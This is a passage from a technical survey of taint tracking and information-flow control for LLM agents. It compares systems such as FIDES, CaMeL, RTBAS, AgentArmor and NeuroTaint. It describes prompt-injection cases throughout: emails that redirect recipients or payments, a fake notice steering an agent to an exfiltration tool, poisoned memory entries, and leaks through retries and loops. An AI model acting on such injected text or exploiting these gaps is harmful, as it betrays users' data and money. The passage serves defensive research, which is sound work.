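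An interpreter can combine this with tracking at run time, because it already has the syntax tree. When it reaches an `if`, it lists the variables that either branch assigns, and after the branch it joins the condition's label to all of them. In the example, `ask_bob` becomes untrusted whether or not the email is urgent, so the second condition and `recipient` become untrusted too. *First-order Gradual Information Flow Types with Gradual Guarantees* (2020) compares several monitors on a small program and finds a traditional monitor of this hybrid kind the most precise. Simple assignments are easy to find in the short programs that planner models write. Finding every change to a list or dictionary is harder, because a branch may change it through another variable that refers to the same object.

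A tracker that sees only the code that runs has to stop some programs early instead. The no-sensitive-upgrade rule permits an assignment to x only if

pc ⊑ ℓ(x),

meaning that the label of the current conditions may flow into the label x already has. Bichhawat, Rajani and colleagues (2015), in *Generalizing Permissive-Upgrade in Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*, credit the rule to Steve Zdancewic. Austin and Flanagan developed it in *Efficient Purely-Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (2009). In the program above, the interpreter stops at `ask_bob = False`, because the condition is untrusted and `ask_bob` is trusted. An attacker can still stop the agent by writing "urgent", but can no longer send the message to Alice.

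The rule stops the program even if nothing ever reads `ask_bob` again. In 2010, Austin and Flanagan proposed the permissive-upgrade rule, which lets the assignment go ahead and marks the variable as "partially leaked". The program stops only if it later branches on that variable. Their version covered two labels and simple combinations of them, and Bichhawat and colleagues extended it to any lattice. In the JavaScript programs that Staicu and colleagues studied, the no-sensitive-upgrade rule raised 5.46 times as many alarms on average as permissive upgrade, though most of the alarms from permissive upgrade were also false.

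Garby and colleagues apply the no-sensitive-upgrade rule to an agent's conversation with a model, because not sending a message can also reveal information. Their interpreter stops the program from adding a message to a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret.

### Non-interference and explicit secrecy

Non-interference, the property that Garby and colleagues proved for their language, goes back to *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) by Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer. Write s₁ ~ s₂ if two states agree on everything trusted and differ only in untrusted data. A program is non-interfering if, whenever it turns s₁ into t₁ and s₂ into t₂,

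s₁ ~ s₂ implies t₁ ~ t₂.

The program with `ask_bob` fails this test in strict mode. Two mailboxes that differ only in one email lead to two different recipients, both with trusted labels.

The usual version of the definition is termination-insensitive: it compares only runs that finish, so it tolerates what an observer can learn from a run that stops. The no-sensitive-upgrade rule needs this allowance, because it works by stopping programs. For their probabilistic version, Garby and colleagues also prove a limit on how much this allowance can leak. If μ and ν are the distributions of trusted results for two inputs that differ only in untrusted data, then

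Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2,

where Δ is the statistical distance between the distributions and div is the probability that a run does not finish. If 10% of runs fail to finish on either input, the probability of any trusted result can differ by at most ten percentage points. If every run finishes, it cannot differ at all.

Explicit secrecy is weaker. Schoepe, Balliu, Pierce and Sabelfeld defined it in *Explicit Secrecy: A Policy for Taint Tracking* (2016). It considers one run at a time and keeps only the commands that ran, without the tests that selected them. These commands form a function g from the starting state to the final state, and the requirement is that

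s₁ ~ s₂ implies g(s₁) ~ g(s₂).

The original definition concerns secrets, but it works the same way for integrity. If an urgent email leads the four-line program to choose Alice, g is "set `recipient` to alice". That function gives the same result for every email, so the run satisfies the definition even though the email determined the recipient.

Staicu and colleagues also use an intermediate property, observable secrecy. It keeps the tests but replaces each branch that did not run with an empty one.

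| Flows the tracker follows | Property | Email chooses in an `if`/`else` | Email chooses through `ask_bob` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit only (ordinary setting) | explicit secrecy | missed | missed |
| Also branches that run (strict mode) | observable secrecy | caught | missed |
| Also branches that do not run | non-interference | caught | caught |

### Would non-interference forbid too much?

FIDES guarantees only explicit secrecy for confidential data. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary who sees the sequence of tool calls may learn something from the agent's decisions. They argue that non-interference would be too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid any call with publicly visible effects after a call that may have read a secret. They note that many practical systems, including TaintDroid, also provide only explicit secrecy.

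The argument is convincing for an agent whose planner model reads each result before choosing the next call, because every later call then depends on everything the model has read. *GIF* (2026) makes a similar point about the model itself. Any token may weakly affect any later one, so a rule that permits no influence becomes too conservative or impractical to check. When a planner model writes its program before reading any data, later calls need not depend on that data. If the program fetches an email and then, outside any branch, sends a fixed message to Bob, the email influences neither the decision to send nor the message, so non-interference allows the program to send it.

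How much the stronger property forbids therefore depends on how often tasks require a decision based on data. Costa and colleagues checked which AgentDojo tasks could be solved by one fixed sequence of calls and one final response, whatever the data contained. The calls may pass data along in variables and may include queries to a quarantined model. A fixed sequence can't, for example, check the latest emails for a meeting invitation and create a calendar event only if there is one. No such sequence exists for 5% of the office tasks, 10% of the travel tasks, 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of the Slack tasks.

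Garby and colleagues tested a non-interfering agent, Randori, on the banking tasks, which depend heavily on data, so non-interference should considerably reduce the number completed. Each of the 16 tasks ran three times. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs, while CaMeL completed 32 without its policy checks and 18 with them. But Randori's planner model can endorse chosen values in advance, which weakens the integrity guarantee. Without endorsements, and so with no exceptions to non-interference, Randori completed 30 runs instead of 36 with the model Qwen3.7-plus and 26 instead of 31 with MiMo-v2.5, still more than half of the runs in each case.

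The comparison with CaMeL is rough because it covers only 16 tasks, which gives margins of error of around 20 percentage points, and because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. The results also don't show how much of the drop in performance comes from tracking conditions. Garby and colleagues note that changing one rule would make their interpreter ignore control flow, but their benchmark table doesn't include that variant. Still, the results are evidence against the claim that non-interference makes an agent useless, at least when the planner model writes its program in advance.

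The benefit of tracking conditions is also uncertain. Staicu and colleagues studied 56 JavaScript programs with known security problems. Tracking explicit flows alone was enough to detect the problem in all 46 server-side programs, including all 39 with integrity flaws. For some of the ten browser programs, which collected private information about users, detection also required tracking observable implicit flows. Tracking hidden flows revealed no further problems. The share of assignments labeled sensitive was 45.4% smaller when the tracker followed only explicit flows than when it also followed observable implicit ones.

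Staicu and colleagues attribute the result for the server programs to the fact that the programmers made mistakes but were not trying to evade the tracker. The same is true of a planner model that has read only the user's request. But to exploit most of the injection flaws in the study, an attacker has to get a string of code into the program, and a string normally travels by an explicit flow. An agent can do harm by choosing the wrong one of two trusted recipients, or by making a trusted payment too many times. The JavaScript results may therefore understate how much implicit flows matter for agents.

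### Leaks through loops, errors and timing

An observer can sometimes learn a secret from how a program runs, even when no labelled value reaches a sink. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller discuss leaks through loop counts, exceptions and timing. They suggest remedies for each but report no experiments with them.

Their example of a loop leak is a program that fetches a harmless page as many times as a secret number specifies, so anyone who can read the server's log can learn the number by counting the requests. Tallam and Miller propose that the interpreter switch to strict mode when a secret determines the length of a loop. It would then block calls that change anything, or ask the user to confirm them. They also suggest capping the number of rounds or combining repeated calls into a single request. A cap would also limit the damage from the invoice with 1,000 lines, but the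 agent would still make every payment up to the cap. Combining calls hides the count only if the size of the combined request does not reveal it.

Exceptions leak because a program may fail only when a secret meets some condition, so each failure or success reveals one bit. Tallam and Miller propose that operations return an ordinary result marked "ok" or "error", and that the code for both cases take the same time. Errors returned as values are also easier to track, because they can carry labels like any other value.

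Garby and colleagues found a more serious form of this leak in the code around CaMeL's interpreter. When a plan fails, an ordinary Python loop prompts the planner model for another, and the interpreter does not track that loop. Each attempt can reveal one bit, such as whether the policy blocked a call, and an attacker who can keep the attempts going can extract a whole secret. CaMeL censors the error messages it returns to the planner model, but this gives no formal guarantee.

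Randori avoids the problem with a practice phase. The planner model first tests and repairs its program using simulated tools, which return made-up data that no attacker can influence. Only the finished program runs on real data. This also prevents a failed attempt from sending the same email or payment twice. However, practice cannot reveal every error that real data will cause, and Randori cannot repair the program once the real run has begun.

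Tallam and Miller suggest limiting timing leaks by removing precise clocks, adding random delays, running calls on a fixed schedule and padding sensitive operations to their longest possible duration. Padding works well for cryptographic routines that take microseconds, but it would slow an agent down considerably, because its calls to language models can take anything from a second to several minutes. Costa and colleagues exclude timing and network packet length from their model, and Staicu and colleagues also ignore timing. These channels matter mostly for confidentiality, because an attacker who wants the agent to pay the wrong person gains little from knowing how long the payment took.

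### Typed languages for plans

A type checker reads the whole program before it runs, including branches that a particular run will skip. In the purpose-built language that Tallam and Miller propose, the types would include security labels, and a program could not inspect or modify itself. They list the language's features but give no design or implementation.

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, built a system of this kind using an existing language, Haskell. The model writes a Haskell program, and the system runs it only if it passes the type checker. Otherwise the model gets the error message and tries again. A type error depends on the program's text, not on the data it will process, so these retries do not leak information the way CaMeL's do.

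Their main example is an agent that compiles a bibliography and may write only entries from the computer science database DBLP. The function that writes to the file accepts only values of the type `Trusted Bib`, which the agent's code can obtain only by fetching them from DBLP. The agent can sort and filter the entries, but it cannot turn a string of its own into a trusted entry. A second type limits which operations the program may perform, so it cannot bypass the rule by calling Haskell's general file-writing function.

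The types in this example control where data comes from, but they do not stop an untrusted condition from choosing between two trusted entries. For full information-flow control, Zhou and colleagues use LIO, an established Haskell library that also checks labels at run time. Some run-time checks are hard to avoid in an agent, because an email's label may depend on its sender. Zhou and colleagues require the developer's own code, including the retry logic, to be written in the same typed language so that the guarantee covers the whole application.

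Using types does not remove the conflict between information-flow policies and tasks that need untrusted data. Garby and colleagues cite results in which the Haskell system completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without these policies and 8 with them, compared with 7 for CaMeL under the same conditions.

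## What happens to taint when data passes through a language model?

The rules so far depend on knowing how each operation uses its inputs. An interpreter can record that `invoice + 20` uses two numbers, and a type checker can determine which variables a branch may change. When a program sends text to a language model, the interpreter can still record what was sent, but nobody can tell which part of it affected the answer.

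A model computes each word of its answer from all the text it has received, so any input word may affect any output word. In the ACME program, the quarantined model read a question and an email and returned 430. Comparing the answer with the email would link the number to the email, but text comparison fails for many other answers. If the model answers "yes" when asked whether an email is urgent, the word "yes" may not appear in the email, and a translation may share very few words with the original. Matches can also be accidental, since a 20 in the answer may come from the user's request even if an email also mentions 20.

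Deleting parts of the input and rerunning the model gives better evidence, but it can also mislead. If two emails contain the same address, deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged, even though the answer depends on having at least one of them. Asking the model for its sources produces a list of citations, which doesn't record what influenced the answer. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, points out that a false item in memory can cause an action without supporting anything. Instructions injected into an email could also change the list of sources.

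The safe rule is to treat the whole model call as one operation and everything the model read as its parents. If the model read messages m₁, …, mₙ, then

ℓ(answer) = ℓ(m₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(mₙ).

A single untrusted message makes the model's answer untrusted, however long the rest of the input is. This rule misses no explicit flow, because the messages given to the model determine the probability of every possible answer. The rule causes few problems for a quarantined model, which reads one email and one question and returns one value. It causes many more for a planner model that reads every tool result before choosing its next step, because one untrusted result makes every later step untrusted.

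### One label for the whole conversation

Costa and colleagues first apply the rule to an ordinary agent loop, in which the planner model reads everything. The system keeps the conversation history and a single context label for all of it. Each step works as follows:

1. A new message arrives, and the system joins its label to the context label.
2. The planner model reads the history, and its answer gets the context label.
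3. If the answer is a tool call, the call and each of its arguments get that label as well.
4. The system checks these labels against the policy and runs the tool only if the check succeeds.
5. The result gets the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool read. Whatever the tool writes gets the same label.

One of Costa and colleagues' examples is a request to read the top three emails in a mailbox and send them to someone as a Slack message. If the recipient is a colleague named Bob, the conversation develops like this:

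| Step | New message | Its label | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the user's request | trusted | trusted |
| 2 | call to `read_emails(number=3)` | trusted | trusted |
| 3 | the three emails | untrusted | untrusted |
| 4 | call to `send_message(to="bob", message="…")` | untrusted | untrusted |

A policy that allows consequential actions only on trusted data blocks step 4. The name `"bob"` is untrusted here, even though the user typed it, because the model wrote the argument after reading the emails. One of them could have contained an instruction to write a different name.

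The taint then stays for the rest of the conversation. Suppose the user also asked the agent to book a meeting room for Friday. The booking is unrelated to the emails, but the model chooses the call with the emails in its context, so the policy blocks it too. This happens even if the emails contain no attack and have no effect on the model's choice. If the agent had booked the room before opening the mailbox, the policy would have allowed the call.

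The order of tool calls affects taint, and unnecessary calls can add to it. Costa and colleagues describe a Slack task in which GPT-4o fetched the list of channels, although the user had already named the channel. The list was untrusted and lowered the integrity of everything that followed. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the traditional name for this problem, "label creep".

The same rule can work below the level of the agent. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes Argus, a monitor that runs in the operating system and protects secrets such as passwords. Argus taints any process that opens a sensitive file, and any file that a tainted process opens for writing. Tool output reaches the agent through a pipe, so the agent becomes tainted too, along with every command it starts during the rest of the session. If the model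 copies a secret into a later command, that command is therefore tainted, whatever form the copy takes. Commands unrelated to the secret are also tainted, which is presumably why Argus does not block every tainted command. Instead, a tainted command loses its automatic approval, and a separate auditor judges it.

### Hiding untrusted fields behind variable names

FIDES, the planner that Costa and colleagues propose, prevents the context label from rising. Before it adds a tool result to the conversation, it compares the label of each part of the result with the context label. If adding a part would raise the context label, FIDES stores that part in memory with its label and puts a variable name in its place. The planner model can use the name as an argument without reading the contents:

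```
read_emails(number=3)
send_message(to="bob", message=#read_emails_0)
```

Just before the second call, FIDES replaces the variable name with the stored emails and their label:

| Part of the second call | Without variables | With variables |
|---|---|---|
| the decision to call `send_message` | untrusted | trusted |
| `to`, "bob" | untrusted | trusted |
| `message`, the emails | untrusted | untrusted |

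The emails are still untrusted, but their label now applies only to the argument that contains them. A policy can require a trusted call and a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message. A stricter policy that requires every argument to be trusted would still block the call. Booking the meeting room passes under either policy, because the planner model has read only the user's request and some variable names.

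Willison's Dual LLM pattern also keeps data in variables, but it hides all of the data. FIDES hides part of the data only if that part's label is more restrictive than the context label. In a list of emails, it might replace each subject and body with a variable but leave the time of arrival visible. If the tool labels the whole list as untrusted, the planner model receives a single variable that doesn't show how many emails there are. If the context is already untrusted, FIDES shows new untrusted data directly, since hiding it would no longer protect anything.

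Some tasks require a model to read the hidden text. If the user asks for a summary of the three emails, the planner model can pass `#read_emails_0` to a quarantined model, which stores its summary in a new variable. The label of the summary is the join of the context label and the labels of all the variables the quarantined model read. An attacker cannot redirect the message, but as Costa and colleagues note, one of the emails could still make the summary come out empty. The planner model can also open a variable with a tool called `inspect`. That adds the contents to the conversation and raises the context label, just as if FIDES had never hidden them. (A quarantined model restricted to a yes-or-no answer offers a compromise, since so short an answer can hardly contain an injection.)

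Hiding keeps the guarantee of the join rule, because the context label still covers everything the planner model has read. It also lets FIDES finish tasks that the policy would block if nothing were hidden. However, the planner model has to plan with some of the data hidden. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the subject lines of the transactions but showed the amounts and dates. The planner model judged one transaction suspicious by its amount and changed the password without reading any subject line. The context was still trusted, so the policy allowed the change.

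Costa and colleagues rightly count this as correct behaviour under the policy. But they labelled a field as untrusted only if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it. In a real bank account, the sender of a payment chooses the amount, so a stranger could trigger the password change with one large transfer.

### Tracking only the inputs that mattered

Variables help if the planner model does not need to read the data, but not once an agent has read it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), which covers coding agents, explains that labels can get lost when models paraphrase and combine their inputs, but that distrusting all derived content could stop much of an agent's useful work. Several research groups have therefore looked for a rule between these extremes.

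Suppose an agent has read an untrusted newsletter for an earlier request. The user now asks it to tell Bob when tomorrow's meeting starts, and a trusted calendar contains the answer. The join rule marks the message to Bob as untrusted because the newsletter is still in the context. To apply a finer rule, the system would have to establish that the newsletter did not influence the message.

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) proposes passing on only the labels of the inputs that influenced the response. As Costa and colleagues describe the method, the system identifies which messages influenced the response, then regenerates it from those messages alone. In the example, it would regenerate the message to Bob from the request and the calendar entry. If the new message is about as good as the old one, the system uses it and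 labels it trusted.

The second generation makes the label safe. The newsletter was not in the model's input when it wrote the final message, so the join of the labels on the request and the calendar entry covers all of that input. Siddiqui and colleagues built one version that places retrieved documents in the prompt, and another that uses a k-nearest-neighbours language model, which adjusts its predictions with similar passages from a store of text. They compared their method with a baseline in which a model predicts the label of its own output. In an agent setting, their method improved on this baseline in more than 85% of cases. The figure measures how permissive the labels were, not how many attacks succeeded.

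Zhong and colleagues object that searching for the smallest sufficient set of inputs takes exponential time in the worst case. They say even the optimised version needs 16 to 64 extra model calls for a typical scheme with four to six levels of labels. They add that the method labels a response but does not define what happens to the label when the response is a tool call.

Their own system, RTBAS, selects the inputs before the model generates its final response. It divides the history into regions, each with its own label, and then takes three steps:

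1. A dependency screener picks the regions that seem relevant to the next response.
2. The system joins the labels of those regions into one label ℓ.
3. The system removes every region whose label is more restrictive than ℓ, and the model generates its response from what remains.

The response gets the label ℓ. If the response contains a tool call that the policy does not allow at that label, RTBAS prompts the user to confirm the call.

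Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model that reads the history, in which each region is marked, and lists the relevant regions. The other measures attention, the numbers inside a model that indicate how much weight it gives to each part of its input. This screener needs an output to analyse, so the agent's model first writes a preliminary message from the full history, used only for this analysis. Commercial models do not reveal their attention numbers, so the screener runs a small open model on the history and the preliminary message and feeds that model's attention numbers to a trained classifier.

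Neither screener is very accurate. The classifier was right in 81% of test cases. In a separate test on private data, the language model screener found exactly the right set of labels about 70% of the time, and the attention screener 57%. If RTBAS used these judgements only to attach labels, an attacker could exploit many of the errors. But RTBAS also removes the excluded text, so an error mostly harms usability rather than security. If the screener wrongly selects the newsletter, the user gets an unnecessary question. If it leaves out something from the newsletter that the message to Bob needs, the model may fail the task.

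RTBAS removes text by label rather than by relevance. With only two labels, the screener effectively decides whether the next step needs any untrusted text. If that step needs one untrusted email, an unrelated untrusted newsletter stays too. With a separate label for each writer, the system could keep the email and drop the newsletter.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. It could not stop one office attack because the injected text was in a region labelled as the user's own writing. Without attacks, the share of tasks completed fell by 10% with the language model screener and by 7.4% with the attention screener. This test skipped disallowed calls rather than asking a user. In the Slack tasks, completion fell to 22% and 33% respectively. Many of those tasks require the agent to read a website and act on its contents, and better screening would not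 help when the untrusted text is relevant to the task.

Regenerating an answer and removing text beforehand both protect against explicit flows even if the selection is wrong. They do not give full non-interference, because something has to read the untrusted text to make the selection. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the rent unless an email from the landlord says it is already paid. If the email's wording causes the screener to mark it irrelevant, RTBAS removes it, and the agent makes a payment call that is labeled trusted. The sender has influenced the decision, even though the model wrote the call without the email in its context. The sender has much less influence than in an ordinary injection, since they can only affect which text is removed.

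*AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent's context unchanged and rebuilds a dependency graph from the record of the run. The nodes are the prompts, the tool results, the names of the tools called and each of their arguments. Before a tool runs, a language model infers from the record which earlier nodes led to the choice of tool and which supplied each argument. A registry adds information missing from the record, such as the fact that `git_clone` creates a local folder from the contents at a web address. AgentArmor then passes labels along the edges, combining them with the usual join.

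This is the same transitive check an interpreter performs, except that a language model predicts the edges. For the message to Bob, it would probably draw edges from the request and the calendar entry but not from the newsletter. If the newsletter contained an injection that changed the recipient, the planner model has already processed it and may have followed it. Unless the analysing model detects this and adds the missing edge, the attacker's address is labelled trusted and the guarantee fails. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully guarantee that this reasoning is correct and that attackers may find a way past it.

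On AgentDojo, AgentArmor reduced the attack success rate to 3%, and the agent completed 72% of its tasks, compared with 73% without a defence. In the same comparison, CaMeL let no attacks through, but the agent completed 48% of its tasks. Most of AgentArmor's failures came from tasks like one where the user tells the agent to read a file of notices from a landlord and follow the instructions precisely. The analysis traces the resulting tool calls to the user's request, so by default it treats the file's contents as trusted. AgentArmor has a setting that forbids such tasks, which stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work.

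### Auditing a run after it has finished

NeuroTaint, the system in *Ghost in the Agent*, does not try to stop a call. It examines the log of a finished run and reports which untrusted sources reached which sinks. It looks for three kinds of flow:

- **Explicit content propagation.** Text from the source appears in an argument, possibly reworded. A web page might tell a research agent to include a patient's medical history in its report "in polished analyst language".
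- **Implicit control influence.** The source determines which tool the agent calls, but none of its text appears in the arguments.
- **Asynchronous provenance reuse.** The agent stores the data in one session and uses it in another.

For the explicit kind, NeuroTaint runs a series of tests, from the most exact to the most general. It appends a unique random code to each source text and looks for the code in later arguments. It then looks for overlapping wording. If it finds none, it converts the source and the argument into vectors that represent their meaning and measures the angle between them, first for the whole document and then for short passages. If all these tests find nothing, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call without the source.

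To evaluate the system, its developers built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios on 20 agent frameworks. In half of them untrusted data reaches or influences a sink, and in the other half a source and a sink both appear but have no connection. NeuroTaint missed 13 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms. That gives an F1 score of 0.928, where F1 combines precision P, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall R, the share of real flows found:

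F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A baseline named FIDES missed 92 flows and raised 106 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.522. The baseline does not behave like the system that Costa and colleagues describe, so the difference is less decisive than it looks.

*Ghost in the Agent* describes the baseline as a rule that treats a known path from a source tool to a sink tool as strong evidence of a flow. In its example of a flow that FIDES misses, a web search returns a false "compliance" notice telling the agent to submit its results to an outside address. The agent obeys and calls `http_exfil` instead of the tool it would normally use. According to the paper, FIDES cannot connect the notice to the call because the notice changed which tool the agent chose, not the contents of the call.

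A context label handles the redirected call well. Under Costa and colleagues' rules, the search result would make the context untrusted as soon as the planner model read it. The whole next call, including the choice of tool, would be untrusted, and a policy against consequential actions on untrusted data would block it. If FIDES had hidden the search result in a variable, the planner model would not have received the notice.

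The results for each type of scenario point the same way:

| How the data reached the sink | Real flows | Found by NeuroTaint | Found by the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact copy of a marker | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| copied string | 15 | 15 | 7 |
| rewording over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| changed choice of tool | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| another session or another agent | 30 | 28 | 5 |

A context label covers everything the model writes after reading an untrusted source, so within one conversation it cannot miss an exact copy of the source's text. The baseline missed 6 of 15 exact copies. It also raised no alarms on four of the frameworks, which account for 40 of its 92 misses. This suggests that it did not recognise the tools or paths in those frameworks, although the developers say they gave both systems the same list of sources and sinks. Without those four frameworks, its F1 rises to 0.58.

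A detector that flagged all 400 scenarios would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667, which is better than the baseline. A faithful version of the context label would probably come close to these scores, because it would find nearly every flow within a session and also flag most of the harmless scenarios in which the agent reads a source before it uses a sink. The benchmark therefore fairly measures how much a context label over-taints, but not how many attacks it misses. On two older benchmarks, which test whether the agent did something unsafe, NeuroTaint and the baseline had almost identical scores.

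NeuroTaint's score also calls for some caution because its developers designed the benchmark, and several groups of scenarios correspond to particular stages of the detector, such as the one for exact markers. However, they fixed the labels before comparing the two systems, and two of them reviewed every scenario template. In seven of the 13 missed flows, the agent had reworded the text over several steps until its meaning was no longer close enough to the source to be detected. An attacker who knows this could ask for more rewording. NeuroTaint is useful for finding out what happened in a run, including cases where untrusted data changed a decision, which comparing texts would miss. But it isn't guaranteed to catch every flow, and it reports a flow only after the agent has acted, such as after the email has been sent.

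### Data that waits in memory

Many agents save notes at the end of a session and retrieve them later, but the context label is normally lost when the conversation ends. If a note summarises an untrusted email, the next session may begin with a trusted context and load the note as if the user had written it.

One TaintBench scenario uses Mem0, a memory store for agents. On the first day, the agent saves a confidential financial forecast from an untrusted document. On the fourth day, the user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the forecast and writes it into the report. The log of that second session contains a memory lookup but no untrusted document. NeuroTaint saves the taint labels next to the stored text and reloads them when the agent retrieves the text.

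The baseline found 5 of the 30 flows between sessions or agents, and this weakness is more plausible. Costa and colleagues' rules label whatever a tool writes, including a note, and a later read would pick up the label, but only if the software saves labels with the data when a session ends. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a memory system that attaches a label to each entry and keeps it across all later sessions, and suggests running FIDES on top of that system. It also points out that NeuroTaint does not protect its labels cryptographically, so an attacker who can write to the memory store could mark a hostile entry as trusted.

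A saved label can cover a whole session or a single note. If an agent writes its notes after reading a whole conversation, the join rule gives every note the context label. *AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes an operating system for agents, calls this sound but unusable, since one excerpt from a web page taints everything the agent remembers from that session. AgentKernel instead labels each note according to the parts of the conversation that support it. Those parts have to be identified, and an attacker can write text that blurs the boundaries between them. A note may then get a label that marks it as more trustworthy than it is, which cannot happen with one label per session.

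Labels can also become less useful when the agent merges or deletes entries in its memory. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) tested six current models with a memory that records each entry's source. When the system merged a trusted entry with an untrusted one, it labeled the whole result untrusted, including the user's own statements. A model that respected the label then asked the user for the same detail again. Deleting old entries removed legitimate facts along with planted ones.

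The same experiments compared only showing the labels to the model with having the software enforce them by blocking actions that relied on untrusted memories. Showing the labels was nearly enough for four developer-hosted models, but clearly not enough for another hosted model and an open-weight one. If a user later discovers that a source was malicious, the system can remove what came from it only if the agent's own notes kept a record of their origin. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* adds that removal becomes harder once the agent has passed its memories to other agents.

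## How is an argument judged before the tool runs?

A label has no effect until the agent is about to call a tool. At that moment the system works out where each argument came from and compares the answer with the tool's policy. With a dependency graph, the check has four steps:

1. Collect all ancestors of each argument by following the graph's edges backwards.
2. Find the lowest trust level among them.
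3. Compare that level with the one the policy requires for this argument.
4. Allow the call if every argument meets its requirement. Otherwise refuse it or ask the user.

In code, the check looks roughly like this:

```
def lowest_trust(argument):
    lowest  = TRUSTED
    seen    = set()
    waiting = [argument]
    while waiting:
        value = waiting.pop()
        if value in seen:
            continue
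        seen.add(value)
        if not value.parents:                 # a tool result or a literal
            lowest = min(lowest, value.trust)
        waiting.extend(value.parents)
    return lowest

def check(tool, arguments):
    for name, argument in arguments.items():
        if lowest_trust(argument) < required_trust[tool, name]:
            return if_check_fails[tool]       # "refuse" or "ask"
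    return "allow"
```

The set `seen` keeps the search from visiting a value twice when two routes lead to it. Taking the lowest trust level amounts to joining the labels.

Suppose the policy for `send_payment` requires both arguments to be trusted, and the interpreter ignores conditions. For the payment to ACME, the search gives:

| Argument | Values the search visits | Lowest trust | Required | Result |
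|---|---|---|---|---|
| `to`, "ACME" | the literal itself | trusted | trusted | passes |
| `amount`, 450 | 450, 20, 430, the question to the quarantined model, the email's text, the email | untrusted | trusted | fails |

A refusal would leave the invoice unpaid, so a developer would probably have the system ask the user here. The graph makes this question more useful than a general approval prompt, because the system can show that the payee comes from the request and the amount from the latest email. The user then knows to compare the amount with the invoice.

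*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a planner called Prudentia that distinguishes a user's permission to trust data from their approval to perform an action. Approving this payment does not make the 430 euros trusted data, so the check should fail again if the program later uses that number in a second payment.

### Why requirements differ between arguments

If every argument had to be trusted, an agent could never forward an email or send anyone a summary of a web page. Costa and colleagues therefore suggest a policy for `send_message` that requires a trusted recipient but accepts a message based on untrusted content. The recipient determines where the information goes, while the message is only something for the recipient to read. A developer could go through other arguments in the same way:

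| Argument | What an attacker could do by controlling it | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| recipient of an email | send the message to someone else | trusted |
| body of an email | mislead the person who reads it | none |
| account to pay | take the money | trusted |
| amount to pay | take too much | trusted, or confirmed by the user |
| name of a file to fetch | make the agent read a different file | depends on where the file goes next |

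The file name is the hardest of these arguments to judge in advance. In the task about Bob's document, an attacker could alter the meeting notes to name a confidential file instead. If the user supplied Bob's address, the recipient is trusted and the check allows the email, but Bob gets a file he should not see. Requiring a trusted file name would block this attack, but also the original task, because the name appears only in the notes. A rule that allows the email only if the recipient may read the file works better.

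### Trusted actions and permitted flows

A tool call has a label for each argument and a label for the decision to make the call. In FIDES, the decision label is the context label. In an interpreter, it can be the join of the labels of the conditions around the call. Let ℓ₀ be the decision label and ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ the argument labels.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses the names "trusted action" and "permitted flow" for two basic policies. Its version of trusted action looks only at the decision:

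ℓ₀ = trusted.

Costa and colleagues' formal definition also covers every argument:

ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = trusted.

*Flowsh* (2026), which describes a command shell for agents, takes a middle course and covers the decision and all "relevant" arguments. If K is the set of arguments that the developer considers relevant, the condition is

ℓ₀ ⊔ ⨆ᵢ∈K ℓᵢ = trusted.

The three versions produce different results in familiar cases. In the table below, the system labels the decision and the arguments separately, and the relevant arguments are a message's recipient and a payment's payee.

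| Call | Decision | Arguments | Decision only | Decision and relevant arguments | Decision and all arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| send Bob, whom the user named, a summary of some emails | trusted | message untrusted | allow | allow | refuse |
| send a document to an address found in the notes | trusted | recipient untrusted | allow | refuse | refuse |
| pay ACME 20 euros once for each line of an emailed invoice | untrusted | all trusted | refuse | refuse | refuse |

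The version of the policy that checks only the decision gives little protection when a planner writes its whole program in advance. Outside branches and loops, every decision in such a program is trusted, so the policy would allow the attack on Bob's address. FIDES has the same gap when a quarantined model supplies the recipient. In their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues used policies that do not check whether arguments are trusted, so a false address would pass unless a confidentiality rule stopped it.

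Permitted flow is such a rule. If S is the set of people allowed to read the data in an argument, and R is the set of people who will receive it, the policy allows the call only if

R ⊆ S.

When a call sends several pieces of data, every recipient must be allowed to read each piece. In the attack that changes the file name, Bob is not allowed to read the new file, so the policy refuses the email even though the recipient is trusted. If the attacker picks another file that Bob is allowed to read, the call goes through, and Bob gets the wrong document but learns no secret.

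A developer can require both policies or accept either. Requiring both gives the strongest guarantee. *Flowsh* explains that if either is enough, data can still reach people outside its reader set, but only when no attacker could have influenced the decision, a property researchers call robust declassification. For example, a user might ask the agent to send a salary table to an accountant who is not on the table's list of readers. The flow is not permitted, but the action is trusted, so the call passes. Accepting either policy also lets an injected instruction make the agent send a message, as long as everyone who receives it is allowed to read its contents.

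### Three attacks on a check of the last step

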